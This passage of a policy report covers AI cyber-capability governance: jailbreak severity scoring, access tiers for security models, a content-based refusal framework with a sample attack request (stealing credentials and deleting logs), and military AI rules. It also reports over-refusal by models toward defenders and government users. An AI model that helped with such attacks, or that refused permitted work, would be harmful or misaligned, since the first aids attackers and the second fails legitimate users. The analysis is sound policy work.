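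| Discoverability | Finding the technique takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

Capability gain matters most, because a score of zero there ends the assessment at CJS-0. Otherwise, assessors can raise the total, for instance if the jailbreak has exposed a critical unknown flaw in widely used software, but they can't lower it.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in common logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw today would score zero because every scanner detects it, but it would have scored higher in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw.

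Based on Anthropic's own test results, the Amazon jailbreak would presumably also score zero. Anthropic drafted the scale after the dispute, so it isn't surprising that the scale supports its side. But the principle is sound for deciding whether to withdraw one product, because taking Fable 5 offline doesn't protect anyone from an attack that a free model can help with.

The scale's weakness is that its baseline moves as new models are released. Suppose three companies release models in turn, each slightly better at finding flaws than the last. A jailbreak of the second or third model might add almost nothing to what the previous model already offers. Each jailbreak could therefore score close to zero, even though attackers ended up much better equipped than before the first release. A regulator would also need a fixed measure of capability to notice this.

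The think tank CNAS proposed its own criteria on the day of the second letter. Its *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) would consider how many kinds of request a jailbreak works on, whether it works in a single exchange or through long autonomous tasks, how dangerous the result is, and how many people can reproduce the method. It too treats capabilities that are already available as less serious. The main difference is that CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to do the scoring. They would reproduce each reported jailbreak and try it on other companies' models, which would keep the developer's interest in a low score from affecting the result.

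Under the CNAS plan, the response would then depend on severity. Officials could ask for a patch, then for broader changes to the safeguards, then for identity checks on users, and would cut off public access only in the worst cases. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) also calls the lack of proportionate remedies a central problem. In June, the government went from telephone calls to a worldwide licence requirement in about a day.

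### The lawsuit and the reaction abroad

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June after its developers in Canada lost access to the model they worked with. According to CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access*, Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and asked the federal court in Washington to set the order aside. It argued that the department had exceeded its powers and that no export classification covers access to a model in the cloud. Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, feared that officials could do the same to another developer, such as OpenAI (Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*).

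Legion dropped the case after the government withdrew the order (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*). The suit therefore produced no ruling on whether remote access is an export.

At the G7 summit in June, President Emmanuel Macron of France warned that if the United States could "turn off the switch" from one day to the next, it would damage both the economies that build on American AI and the companies that sell it. Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that the export order may have reflected a legitimate security concern and that Europeans shouldn't read it as a deliberate "kill switch" against them. He is probably right about the motive, since the order made no distinction between allies and rivals, but that doesn't help a hospital in Lyon that relies on the model to check its software.

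In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) compare the episode with satellite navigation. The United States once deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal, and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. That possibility was enough to make Europe pay for its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. Woodward and Rogoyski doubt that most countries can afford to do the same with frontier AI, and recommend negotiated guarantees of access, shared regional capacity and open-weight models as a reserve.

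Open-weight models were only a partial replacement for attackers or defenders that summer. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a joint British and American test of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July. Kimi K3 completed AISI's 32-step simulated attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. On 41 exploit-writing tasks, it never achieved the most serious result, running arbitrary code on the target, while the best closed models did so on about 20. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so the gap between the products customers got was smaller. Even so, the results suggest that restricting access to the unfiltered version of a top model could deny an adversary some capability.

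### The end of the model-weight control

While the department was stretching its general powers, the regulations still contained a specific control on AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) had created the control, which covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Exporters needed a licence to send these weights to any country, and officials would refuse it by default for countries outside a short list of allies. The control also covered weights trained abroad in facilities built around American chips.

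The Trump administration stopped enforcing the framework in May 2025 but left the text in place. National Law Review points out that officials could have revived the control without a new rule or notice. But foreign customers could still have sent prompts, because the weights stay on Anthropic's servers, so the control would not have achieved what the June letter did. It mattered more for theft or transfer of the model itself.

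BIS removed the control, along with the rest of the framework, in an interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the new rule addresses remote access by controlling chip exports. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows that the centre provides more than a set amount of remote computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or certain other countries. If the data centre won't supply enough information about its customer checks, the law presumes that the exporter knows. This presumption closes a gap in many end-use controls, which may not apply to a seller that knows too little about the buyer.

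The rule also has an exemption based on purpose, which covers only commercial recommender systems, such as software that suggests products to shoppers. A data centre can provide Chinese companies with computing power used exclusively for these systems if the required report is filed.

The legal powers that Lutnick cited in June did not depend on the framework. The Commerce Department can still send a developer another is-informed letter, and the developer would face the same unresolved question of whether answering a foreigner's prompt is an export.

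## Trusted access programmes and refusal rules

The June export order sorted users by nationality, whereas model providers sort their customers by identity and occupation, then decide request by request what a model will help with. Anthropic's latest pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, is still one underlying model, according to the company's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, and only vetted security and life-science users get Mythos. A capability test on the underlying model could not distinguish the two, so Anthropic applies an authority test to the customer. Refusal rules then serve partly as an intended-use test on each request.

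### Defenders first

Security researchers call the reasoning behind these programmes differential access. A provider controls who can use a model's cyber skills so that defenders gain more from them than attackers do. Refusing everyone doesn't achieve this, because attackers can use open-weight models slightly behind the frontier, steal a better model or, if they work for a state, build their own. A provider that considers only the harm a skill could do may leave hospitals and software makers worse equipped than the people attacking them.

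Differential access comes in three degrees, which a provider can mix.

| Approach | Skills it suits | Who gets access |
|---|---|---|
| Promote access | Lower-risk skills, such as those open-weight models already have | Everyone, with subsidies or outreach for defenders who might not adopt the tools otherwise |
| Manage access | Medium-risk skills, such as writing exploits for research | Defenders the provider has vetted and continues to monitor |
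| Deny by default | Skills that would give an attacker something like a state's abilities | A few selected defenders, or in the extreme case only the developer and governments |

A provider also considers how securely an organization could handle the tool and how many people depend on that organization. These criteria can conflict. A rural water company's customers depend heavily on it, but it may have no security staff. The provider could instead give the model to the firm that supplies or protects the water company's software. For the most dangerous skills, the provider could run simulated attacks on the company's behalf and share only the findings.

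The argument depends on defenders using their head start to fix flaws, and the early evidence is mixed. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 organizations with early access to Mythos Preview had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by June. But it describes verifying, disclosing and patching those flaws as the new bottleneck, and attackers can still exploit flaws that defenders have found but not yet fixed.

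### Project Glasswing and Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the programme on 7 April with 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

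In June Anthropic added about 150 organizations to the programme. They were based in more than 15 countries, and many worked in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. At this stage the programme was close to deny by default, because the company chose the members, mainly by how much damage an attack on them would do.

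Since 6 October, security teams have applied through a wider scheme, whose terms are in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. Existing Glasswing members move into the scheme's top tier.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it unlocks | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that flaws are real | Authorized penetration testing, exploit development | Authorized testing of critical systems such as power grids and flight systems |
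| Who can apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations only | Organizations only |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

An individual needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organization also supplies its legal name, address and registration number. Red Team Access requires evidence of the work. A small testing firm without a recognized credential, for example, must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers, and provide a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months. Anthropic and the US government together review every application for Specialized Access.

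Applicants to the upper tiers attest that they run background checks, control their staff's devices and restrict outbound network traffic. An in-house testing team also confirms that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. This is a general promise about future tests, so Anthropic knows who the testers are but relies on their word that each target's owner has given permission.

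Even after approval, all tiers prohibit mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, extortion and requests with stated malicious intent. Customers must normally let Anthropic retain their data to look for misuse, and for Mythos the default period is 30 days. Organizations that already have an exemption can keep it for internal work.

A tier covers only the customer's own security work. A firm that wants to use the model for clients needs a second approval. If it offers a managed service, its staff must review the finished work before the client sees it, and the client never prompts the model. A client such as a water company can therefore benefit from a restricted model without qualifying to operate it.

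### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI started with broader access. Its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced in April that the company was expanding its scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI now calls the scheme Daybreak.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example of how a model's response depends on the user's level of access. A user asks for a demonstration exploit for a published flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites. The ordinary GPT-5.5 declines and offers safer help, such as a scanner that looks for vulnerable versions. For a vetted defender, the same model writes the exploit and a test server to run it on, but it declines to try the exploit on a live target. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a variant available to a smaller group, carries out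 that test.

OpenAI's Daybreak programme has had two tiers since August. Under the current terms, Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on several general models for defensive work. Daybreak Red adds models trained for security work and covers penetration testing and exploit development. Individuals can apply only for Blue, and they need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key. Only Red reduces refusals on the strongest general models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, so a verified independent researcher faces the same refusals from those models as customers outside the programme.

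OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) measured the difference on advanced requests, such as requests to chain exploits or bypass a login.

| Model and access in August 2026 | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

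OpenAI designed this test, which covers only the kind of work meant for Red. It shows that passing the first identity check gives access to almost none of the riskiest help, but it doesn't measure how much Blue helps with code review or incident response. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders had been facing high refusal rates across frontier models.

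All Daybreak users accept a policy against cyber abuse, which prohibits dual-use activity "with malicious intent, without proper authorization, or in excess of granted authorization". Any one of these is enough to break the policy. A well-meaning tester who exceeds the client's permission violates it, and so does an authorized tester who intends to steal what they find.

### The government-vetted preview of GPT-5.6

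For 13 days in the summer, OpenAI's customers also needed government approval. *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that roughly 20 partners had access to GPT-5.6 Sol when the preview began on 26 June. The company shared names with the government, which gave feedback, according to Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026).

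The model had not crossed OpenAI's Critical threshold. In tests on Chromium and Firefox, it found bugs and some building blocks of exploits but did not produce a complete working exploit on its own. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) objected to making this kind of government process the long-term default because it keeps tools from cyber defenders and foreign partners who need them. The company accepted the process as the quickest way to a broad release, which began on 9 July, according to Quartz (2026).

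During the preview, a customer could pass all of OpenAI's checks and still not have access. Unlike the government, OpenAI publishes the general factors it considers, such as identity and intended use.

### Objections to selective access

Restricted access failed early in at least one case. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that a small group got into Mythos Preview through a contractor's environment on the day Anthropic announced Glasswing. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported about two weeks later that the group had used the model continuously, though not for cyber attacks, and still had access. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no evidence that its core systems were affected.

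Vetting the 50 or so official partners could not have prevented this, because the group never applied. The current programme's security rules partly address the problem by requiring stronger logins and, in the upper tiers, company-controlled devices. But these rules apply only to customers, and the weak point in April was one of Anthropic's suppliers. The incident also raises doubts about monitoring, since a group without permission apparently kept using the model for two weeks.

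Small and foreign defenders have a different complaint, that too few of them have access. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. About 200 organizations had them at the time. Anthropic and OpenAI have since tried to reach more defenders. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* offers $35 million in credits for open-source security and lets business customers scan their own code with Mythos 5 through a separate product. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* invites nonprofits, critical infrastructure organizations and open-source maintainers to apply for subsidized access.

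These measures help someone who wants to find and fix flaws in their own code. They do less for a freelance penetration tester, who can't apply for Anthropic's Red Team tier or OpenAI's Red tier as an individual. Foreign organizations aren't automatically excluded. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, received access. But as the June export order showed, a foreign defender's access depends on the US government as well as the provider.

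The Center for American Progress fears that officials who help choose early partners could play favourites. Providers also have commercial interests. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes organizations lobbying Anthropic for two months to get Mythos Preview. Security vendors compete, so admitting one and rejecting another affects the market as well as the risk of attack.

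OpenAI declined to name the members of a small group it gave full access to GPT-6 Astra's cyber skills, according to Fortune (2026). There is a case for withholding the names, because a list of everyone with an unrestricted model would be useful to thieves, but that doesn't justify hiding the criteria or refusing to reconsider applicants. In August OpenAI removed some individuals' access after finding a fault in its verification process. Those users could reapply if the company invited them to, but failed applicants otherwise could not retry or appeal. Anthropic now lists the documents each kind of applicant needs and lets rejected applicants try again after seven days. These are improvements, although the published terms for its top tier do not explain how the US government's view affects the decision.

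Open-weight models pose the hardest problem for selective access because nobody checks who downloads them. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models comparable to Mythos within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. OpenAI expected in April that advanced cyber capability would soon spread beyond a few American laboratories. The programmes, like other restrictions on models, can therefore only give defenders more time to prepare. A programme that admits 200 organizations in its first two months has to be judged by how much of the world's software those organizations can repair for everybody else before comparable models become widely available.

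### Why a stated purpose proves little

Most people who ask a model about security never apply to a trusted access programme. The provider can judge them only by their request and perhaps some account history. An attacker can lie about the reason for a request, and an honest developer may not think to give one.

In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) show that models can make mistakes when they rely on how a request is framed. They gave three frontier models two requests that called for identical actions and differed only in the opening text. All three refused one and complied with the other. The decision should have been the same for both, because the actions would have had the same effect on the same computers.

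The paper's contributors propose judging help by what it would let someone do and ignoring the claimed motive. Most of them work at Irregular, the firm that tested GPT-6 Astra, and the UK AI Security Institute paid for part of the research.

A claim of good intent is very weak evidence, but an admission of bad intent is useful because few people gain anything by falsely telling a model that they plan to extort a hospital. Anthropic's ban on requests with stated malicious intent therefore makes sense. The framework ignores both kinds of statement, which makes its ratings consistent but discards the limited evidence that a stated purpose can provide.

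### Five questions about a request

Linder and colleagues rate each request on five dimensions. In the example below, a user supplies login details for a company's cloud account and asks an AI agent to find files whose names suggest they contain passwords, download them and then delete the day's activity logs.

| Dimension | What it measures | Scale | Rating of the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the model would carry out | None to near-full automation | Meaningful |
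| Offensive risk | How much harm the attack could do | Negligible to catastrophic | Medium |
| Technical complexity | How much expertise the answer demonstrates | Non-expert to expert with 10 or more years' experience | Apprentice, 1 to 3 years |
| Defensive benefit | How much the answer could improve security | Negligible to essential | Limited |
| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often honest users ask for this | Extremely rare to extremely common | Low |

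The first dimension, how much the model contributes to an attack, separates requests that a ban on whole topics would treat alike. Scanning a private codebase for common flaws is a minimal contribution, while also writing an exploit for each flaw is a meaningful one. If the user then asks the model to find vulnerable targets and attack them, the model is carrying out nearly the entire attack.

The dimensions combine into estimates of danger and benefit. Danger depends on how much the answer raises an attack's chance of success and how much harm a successful attack would do. Contribution and complexity together indicate the increase in the chance of success, because help that replaces years of training makes more difference than help available from a web search. The risk rating gives the harm. Benefit depends on how much the answer improves security and how many legitimate users need it. Complexity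 also affects benefit, since expert help is worth more to a defender who isn't an expert.

Linder and colleagues estimate the danger of a single answer but add up the benefits across all users. They argue that a few capable attackers cause a disproportionate share of the damage, while a helpful model gives many people a small benefit each. One bad answer can therefore outweigh many slightly useful ones.

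A provider turns the ratings into a decision with a series of yes-or-no rules. The strictest policy in the paper uses two dimensions and allows a request only if its risk is low and its defensive benefit is at least moderate. It would refuse the cloud request regardless of the explanation given. Two other sample policies, one more permissive than the other, use all five dimensions. The choice of policy is left to each company because it depends on how much risk the company will accept.

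The ratings also need care. Taken literally, the strict policy would refuse even to convert picture files from one format to another, which the paper gives as an example of negligible defensive benefit. The policy is workable only if another step has already picked out the requests that concern security.

Context can change a request's rating even when the wording barely changes. The paper compares two requests for help making software start automatically, one on Windows and one on a Cisco network device. Three established attack-classification frameworks put both in the same category, but Linder and colleagues rate the Windows request as lower risk, less complex and quite common among honest users. The Cisco request is rarer and requires expertise, and an intruder on such a device is harder to detect.

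The evidence for the framework is still thin. Security experts wrote a set of requests, rated them while ignoring the stated intent, and revised the dimensions whenever two similar requests seemed to deserve different answers. They mostly agreed about contribution but disagreed more about how often honest users make a given request. Their estimates of that frequency depend on where they have worked, and the paper recommends using real traffic data instead. The team did not build an automatic filter, so nobody knows how many attacks one would catch or how many defenders it would block.

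The framework also rates each request separately, so it can miss an attack spread over many requests. OpenAI tries to cover this gap by reviewing flagged accounts across several conversations. A content rule is in effect a capability test applied to one answer instead of a whole model, and like a whole-model test, it can't distinguish an authorized tester from a thief.

### Ten thousand false alarms

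When attacks are rare, even a very accurate filter can flag far more legitimate requests than malicious ones. Suppose users send a million cyber-related requests, of which 100 are malicious. A filter that catches 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 99 malicious requests and 9,999 legitimate ones.

| | Malicious | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 99 | 9,999 | 10,098 |
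| Not flagged | 1 | 989,901 | 989,902 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 10,098 flagged requests, 99 (about 1%) are malicious. The filter interrupts 101 people with legitimate work for each attacker it stops. To make half of the filter's alarms correct while still catching 99 attacks, the provider would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.01%, a hundredth of the assumed rate.

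A second check can help. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI uses classifiers that examine an answer as the model writes it. In higher-risk cases, they can pause the answer while a larger model reads the conversation. If the larger model were as accurate as the first filter and made its mistakes independently, about 98 malicious and 100 legitimate requests would remain blocked. Independence is a generous assumption, because a penetration tester's request that looks like an attack to one model will often look like an attack to another.

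The provider can also make false alarms less disruptive for users. Axios reported that when Anthropic launched Fable 5, it sent some high-risk security questions to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 instead of leaving them unanswered.

### What verified identity adds

Checking who users are helps a provider estimate how likely their requests are to be malicious before any filtering. Suppose verified customers send 300,000 of the million requests, including one of the 100 malicious ones. If the provider stops filtering those customers and keeps the same filter for everyone else, false alarms fall from 9,999 to about 7,000, while the number of malicious requests that get through rises from one to two.

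The benefit goes almost entirely to verified customers. Among everyone else, only about 1.4% of flagged requests are malicious, so the person interrupted is still likely to be an honest developer who hasn't applied. The result also depends on the quality of the checks. If ten of the malicious requests came from verified accounts instead of one, about 11 would get through, with almost no further reduction in false alarms. Those ten users might also have access to a more permissive model, which would make each mistake more serious. This is a reason to keep some filters for verified customers, as both companies do, and to require more evidence for higher tiers.

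Knowing who a user is also helps a provider after the model has answered. The provider can connect requests made over several weeks, ask the user's employer about them, and ban a person who would otherwise open a new account. Linder and colleagues suggest combining their framework with verification, so that a company applies a looser policy to users it knows more about.

Knowing who a customer is doesn't establish which systems they are authorised to attack. To check that, the provider would have to compare each target with the test's rules of engagement, which neither company's published terms require customers to submit.

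## Military approval rules and the dispute over lawful purposes

An armed force gets permission from its own government, because it can't ask the owners of its targets as a hired security tester does. Military rules on offensive AI are therefore mainly tests of authority. They set out who may approve a weapon or an attack and who is responsible for the result.

### Directive 3000.09

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, issued Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. In June 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which required another update within 90 days. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met that deadline.

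The directive defines an autonomous weapon by its function, whether or not it uses AI. Once activated, such a weapon can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", as quoted in *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. A missile that steers itself to a ship the crew has chosen is semi-autonomous, while one that patrols an area and attacks any ship matching a stored description is autonomous. A weapon of the second kind is still autonomous if a supervisor can stop it, because it will attack if the supervisor does nothing.

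Under the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), most autonomous weapons need senior approval twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff sign both approvals. The under secretary for research and engineering also signs the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment also signs the second.

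Testing has to give the department enough confidence that the weapon will work as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and that it is robust enough to keep failures rare and limited. It must also give enough confidence that the weapon will complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else break off or request operator input. Operators need clear controls for switching functions on and off. Department lawyers review the weapon's legality, much as Article 36 reviewers do elsewhere.

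A weapon that changes substantially needs both approvals again. A routine software update might not count, but adding trucks to the target list of a drone approved only for tanks probably would.

| System | Senior review |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapon with no autonomous mode | Not required |
| Supervised autonomous weapon that defends a staffed base, ship or vehicle against sudden or massed attack, and engages only equipment | Not required |
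| Supervised autonomous weapon that defends deployed drones or uncrewed vessels, and engages only equipment | Not required |
| Autonomous weapon that uses non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment | Not required |
| Any other autonomous weapon | Required twice |
| Cyber capabilities, mines, unarmed platforms and unguided munitions | The directive does not apply |

Weapons exempt from senior review still go through the ordinary acquisition process, and officials should document why the exemption applies. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review for urgent military need, but not the legal review.

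The directive doesn't ban any kind of weapon, but it requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise that judgment when deciding to launch a weapon, without approving each strike. Advocates and experts told Breaking Defense, a trade publication, that the 2023 revision made the process clearer and imposed no major new limits. The directive's definition depends on function and its exemptions largely on defensive purpose, so capability and intended use both matter, but only in determining who must approve a weapon.

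### Software that chooses targets

The directive excludes "cyberspace capabilities", so it doesn't cover the AI agents at Army Cyber Command, even if they select a network and attack it on their own. Other rules govern military cyber operations, but they are largely classified, so outsiders can't tell whether a hacking agent has to pass comparable tests.

Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, who wrote the CSIS paper, see a similar gap in how people apply the definition to physical attacks. Officials tend to picture a drone or a loitering munition, but the software that commands the drones may select the targets. Ukraine, for example, uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month and coordinates them through a battle-management system called Delta. Bondar and Mande expect such software eventually to make decisions from detection to attack. They would count any agent that can select and engage targets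 as an autonomous weapon, whether it runs inside a munition or on a command network.

That follows from the directive's logic. But they also describe the proposed scope more loosely, as any military agent whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction. An agent that only ranks intelligence reports could meet that description, and senior officials can't review every such tool. Just Security's July article *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* favours tighter definitions over new ones, because people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised".

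The Pentagon is already planning for more autonomy. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, describes a targeting doctrine that the military revised without announcement in April 2026. The doctrine contrasts current practice, in which a human initiates actions, with future systems in which AI initiates them and humans monitor. It also raises the possibility that the speed of war will require "completely autonomous systems", and it calls for ethical guidelines but does not provide them.

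A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This is compatible with the doctrine because the official was describing current systems and did not promise anything about later ones. The directive would allow later systems to select and strike targets autonomously after senior review.

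### The Geneva talks

Campaigners want some autonomous weapons to be illegal regardless of who approves them. They have pursued this mainly through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols already cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that there is no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon in these discussions.

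According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), the coalition Stop Killer Robots wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest. Under the US directive, a weapon that targets people can go into service if the required officials approve it.

The case for a ban based on targets depends partly on what machines can recognize. Soldiers who are wounded or surrendering are no longer lawful targets, and Georgia Haines, a legal adviser with the Red Cross, says in WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) that autonomous weapons may miss the signs a human would recognize. This problem arises much less often with equipment, such as a parked radar. The directive makes a similar distinction, since its exemptions for supervised defensive weapons apply only when the targets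 are equipment. The distinction is less clear in practice, because a weapon designed to destroy trucks also kills their drivers.

"Meaningful control" is harder to apply because it depends on how a weapon is used. A commander has far more control over a weapon that searches one square kilometre for ten minutes than over the same weapon searching a province for a week. An inspector who examined only the weapon couldn't tell whether it would be under meaningful control, so a ban based on that standard would also need rules about use.

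States disagreed about whether any new rules should be binding. At least 50, including France, Germany, Brazil and Mexico, wanted a strict timetable for binding rules. The United States, Russia and Israel had indicated that they would oppose them, and Washington proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines. Autonomous weapons are already subject to the law of armed conflict, which requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate harm. This is a reason to doubt that a new treaty is essential, but the objection remains that a machine may be unable to apply the existing law.

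A group of governmental experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument but had not settled whether it would be binding. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, urged states to negotiate a protocol based on those elements within a year. During the conference, the International Committee of the Red Cross separately urged states, in *Autonomous weapons* (2026), to act now to preserve meaningful human control.

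The conference ended early on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to continue work for another two years, but no mandate to negotiate a treaty. Decisions there need consensus, so states that want to keep autonomous weapons can block a ban. Supporters of the landmine ban faced the same obstacle and negotiated the Ottawa Convention outside the UN process. Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons could do the same, but a treaty binds only the states that join it, and those most likely to field the weapons might stay out.

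The United States and China reportedly reached a separate understanding that month. After President Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Voice of America. No written statement released after the talks contained the agreement. "Involved" could mean that a person approves every strike. It could also mean only that a person decides to deploy the weapon, and the US directive already expects that.

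### "All lawful purposes"

The main challenge to the Pentagon's authority over military AI has come from Anthropic, one of its suppliers. The Pentagon began using the company's Claude models in military operations in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

By Anthropic's account, summarized in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the department insisted in September 2025 that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". The company says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

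On 27 February 2026 the president ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk. The formal notice arrived on 4 March. Such a designation lets the government exclude a company from defence contracts because of risks such as spying or sabotage, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, began removing Claude from its systems and barred other contractors from using the company as a subcontractor.

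Anthropic gave a different reason for each restriction. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) reports that Anthropic argued current frontier models aren't reliable enough to select and engage targets without human involvement, and that large-scale AI surveillance could threaten Americans' privacy. Better models could eventually resolve the objection about weapons, but they would strengthen the one about surveillance because they would make it possible to monitor more people at lower cost.

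After an early court victory for the government, acting Attorney General Todd Blanche wrote that military authority and operational control belong to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company", MeriTalk reports. Officials also worried that Claude might not perform when commanders needed it. The model had refused some government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material that described violence, according to PJ Media. Anthropic developed a version called Claude Gov to handle more of this work, but a later disagreement over a sensitive operation abroad added to the department's worry.

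Pentagon spokesperson Sean Parnell said in February that the department wanted neither of the disputed uses, mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to the radio station WFMD. If so, accepting Anthropic's terms would have ruled out little that the department wanted to do at the time.

But "lawful" covers more than the denial suggests. The directive allows an autonomous weapon after senior approval, and US agencies have bought Americans' location data from commercial brokers without a warrant. An AI system that combined such records could track many people without breaking existing law. So the two sides could agree about current practice and still disagree about who would decide whether to change it.

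OpenAI agreed at the end of February to let the government use its models for all lawful purposes, with conditions. According to contract excerpts the company published, the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI also kept the models on cloud servers with its own safeguards running, and later added wording against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. Elon Musk's xAI had reportedly accepted use for all lawful purposes a few days earlier.

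OpenAI has said its contract refers to the laws and policies in force when it signed, so later changes would not loosen the terms. Its condition on weapons still rules out less than Anthropic's, because the 2023 directive does not require a human to approve each strike.

### Two laws, two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had designated it under two laws.

| | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
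|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| Risk the law covers, as the court read it | An adversary may sabotage or maliciously subvert a system | Any person may disrupt or manipulate a system, whatever the motive |
| Ruling | Designation unlawful, August 2026 | Designation upheld, 25 September 2026 |

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found that the department had violated Anthropic's right to free speech. She called the evidence for the government's actions "slim" in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). She also found that officials wanted to "make a public example" of the company for criticizing the government, as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

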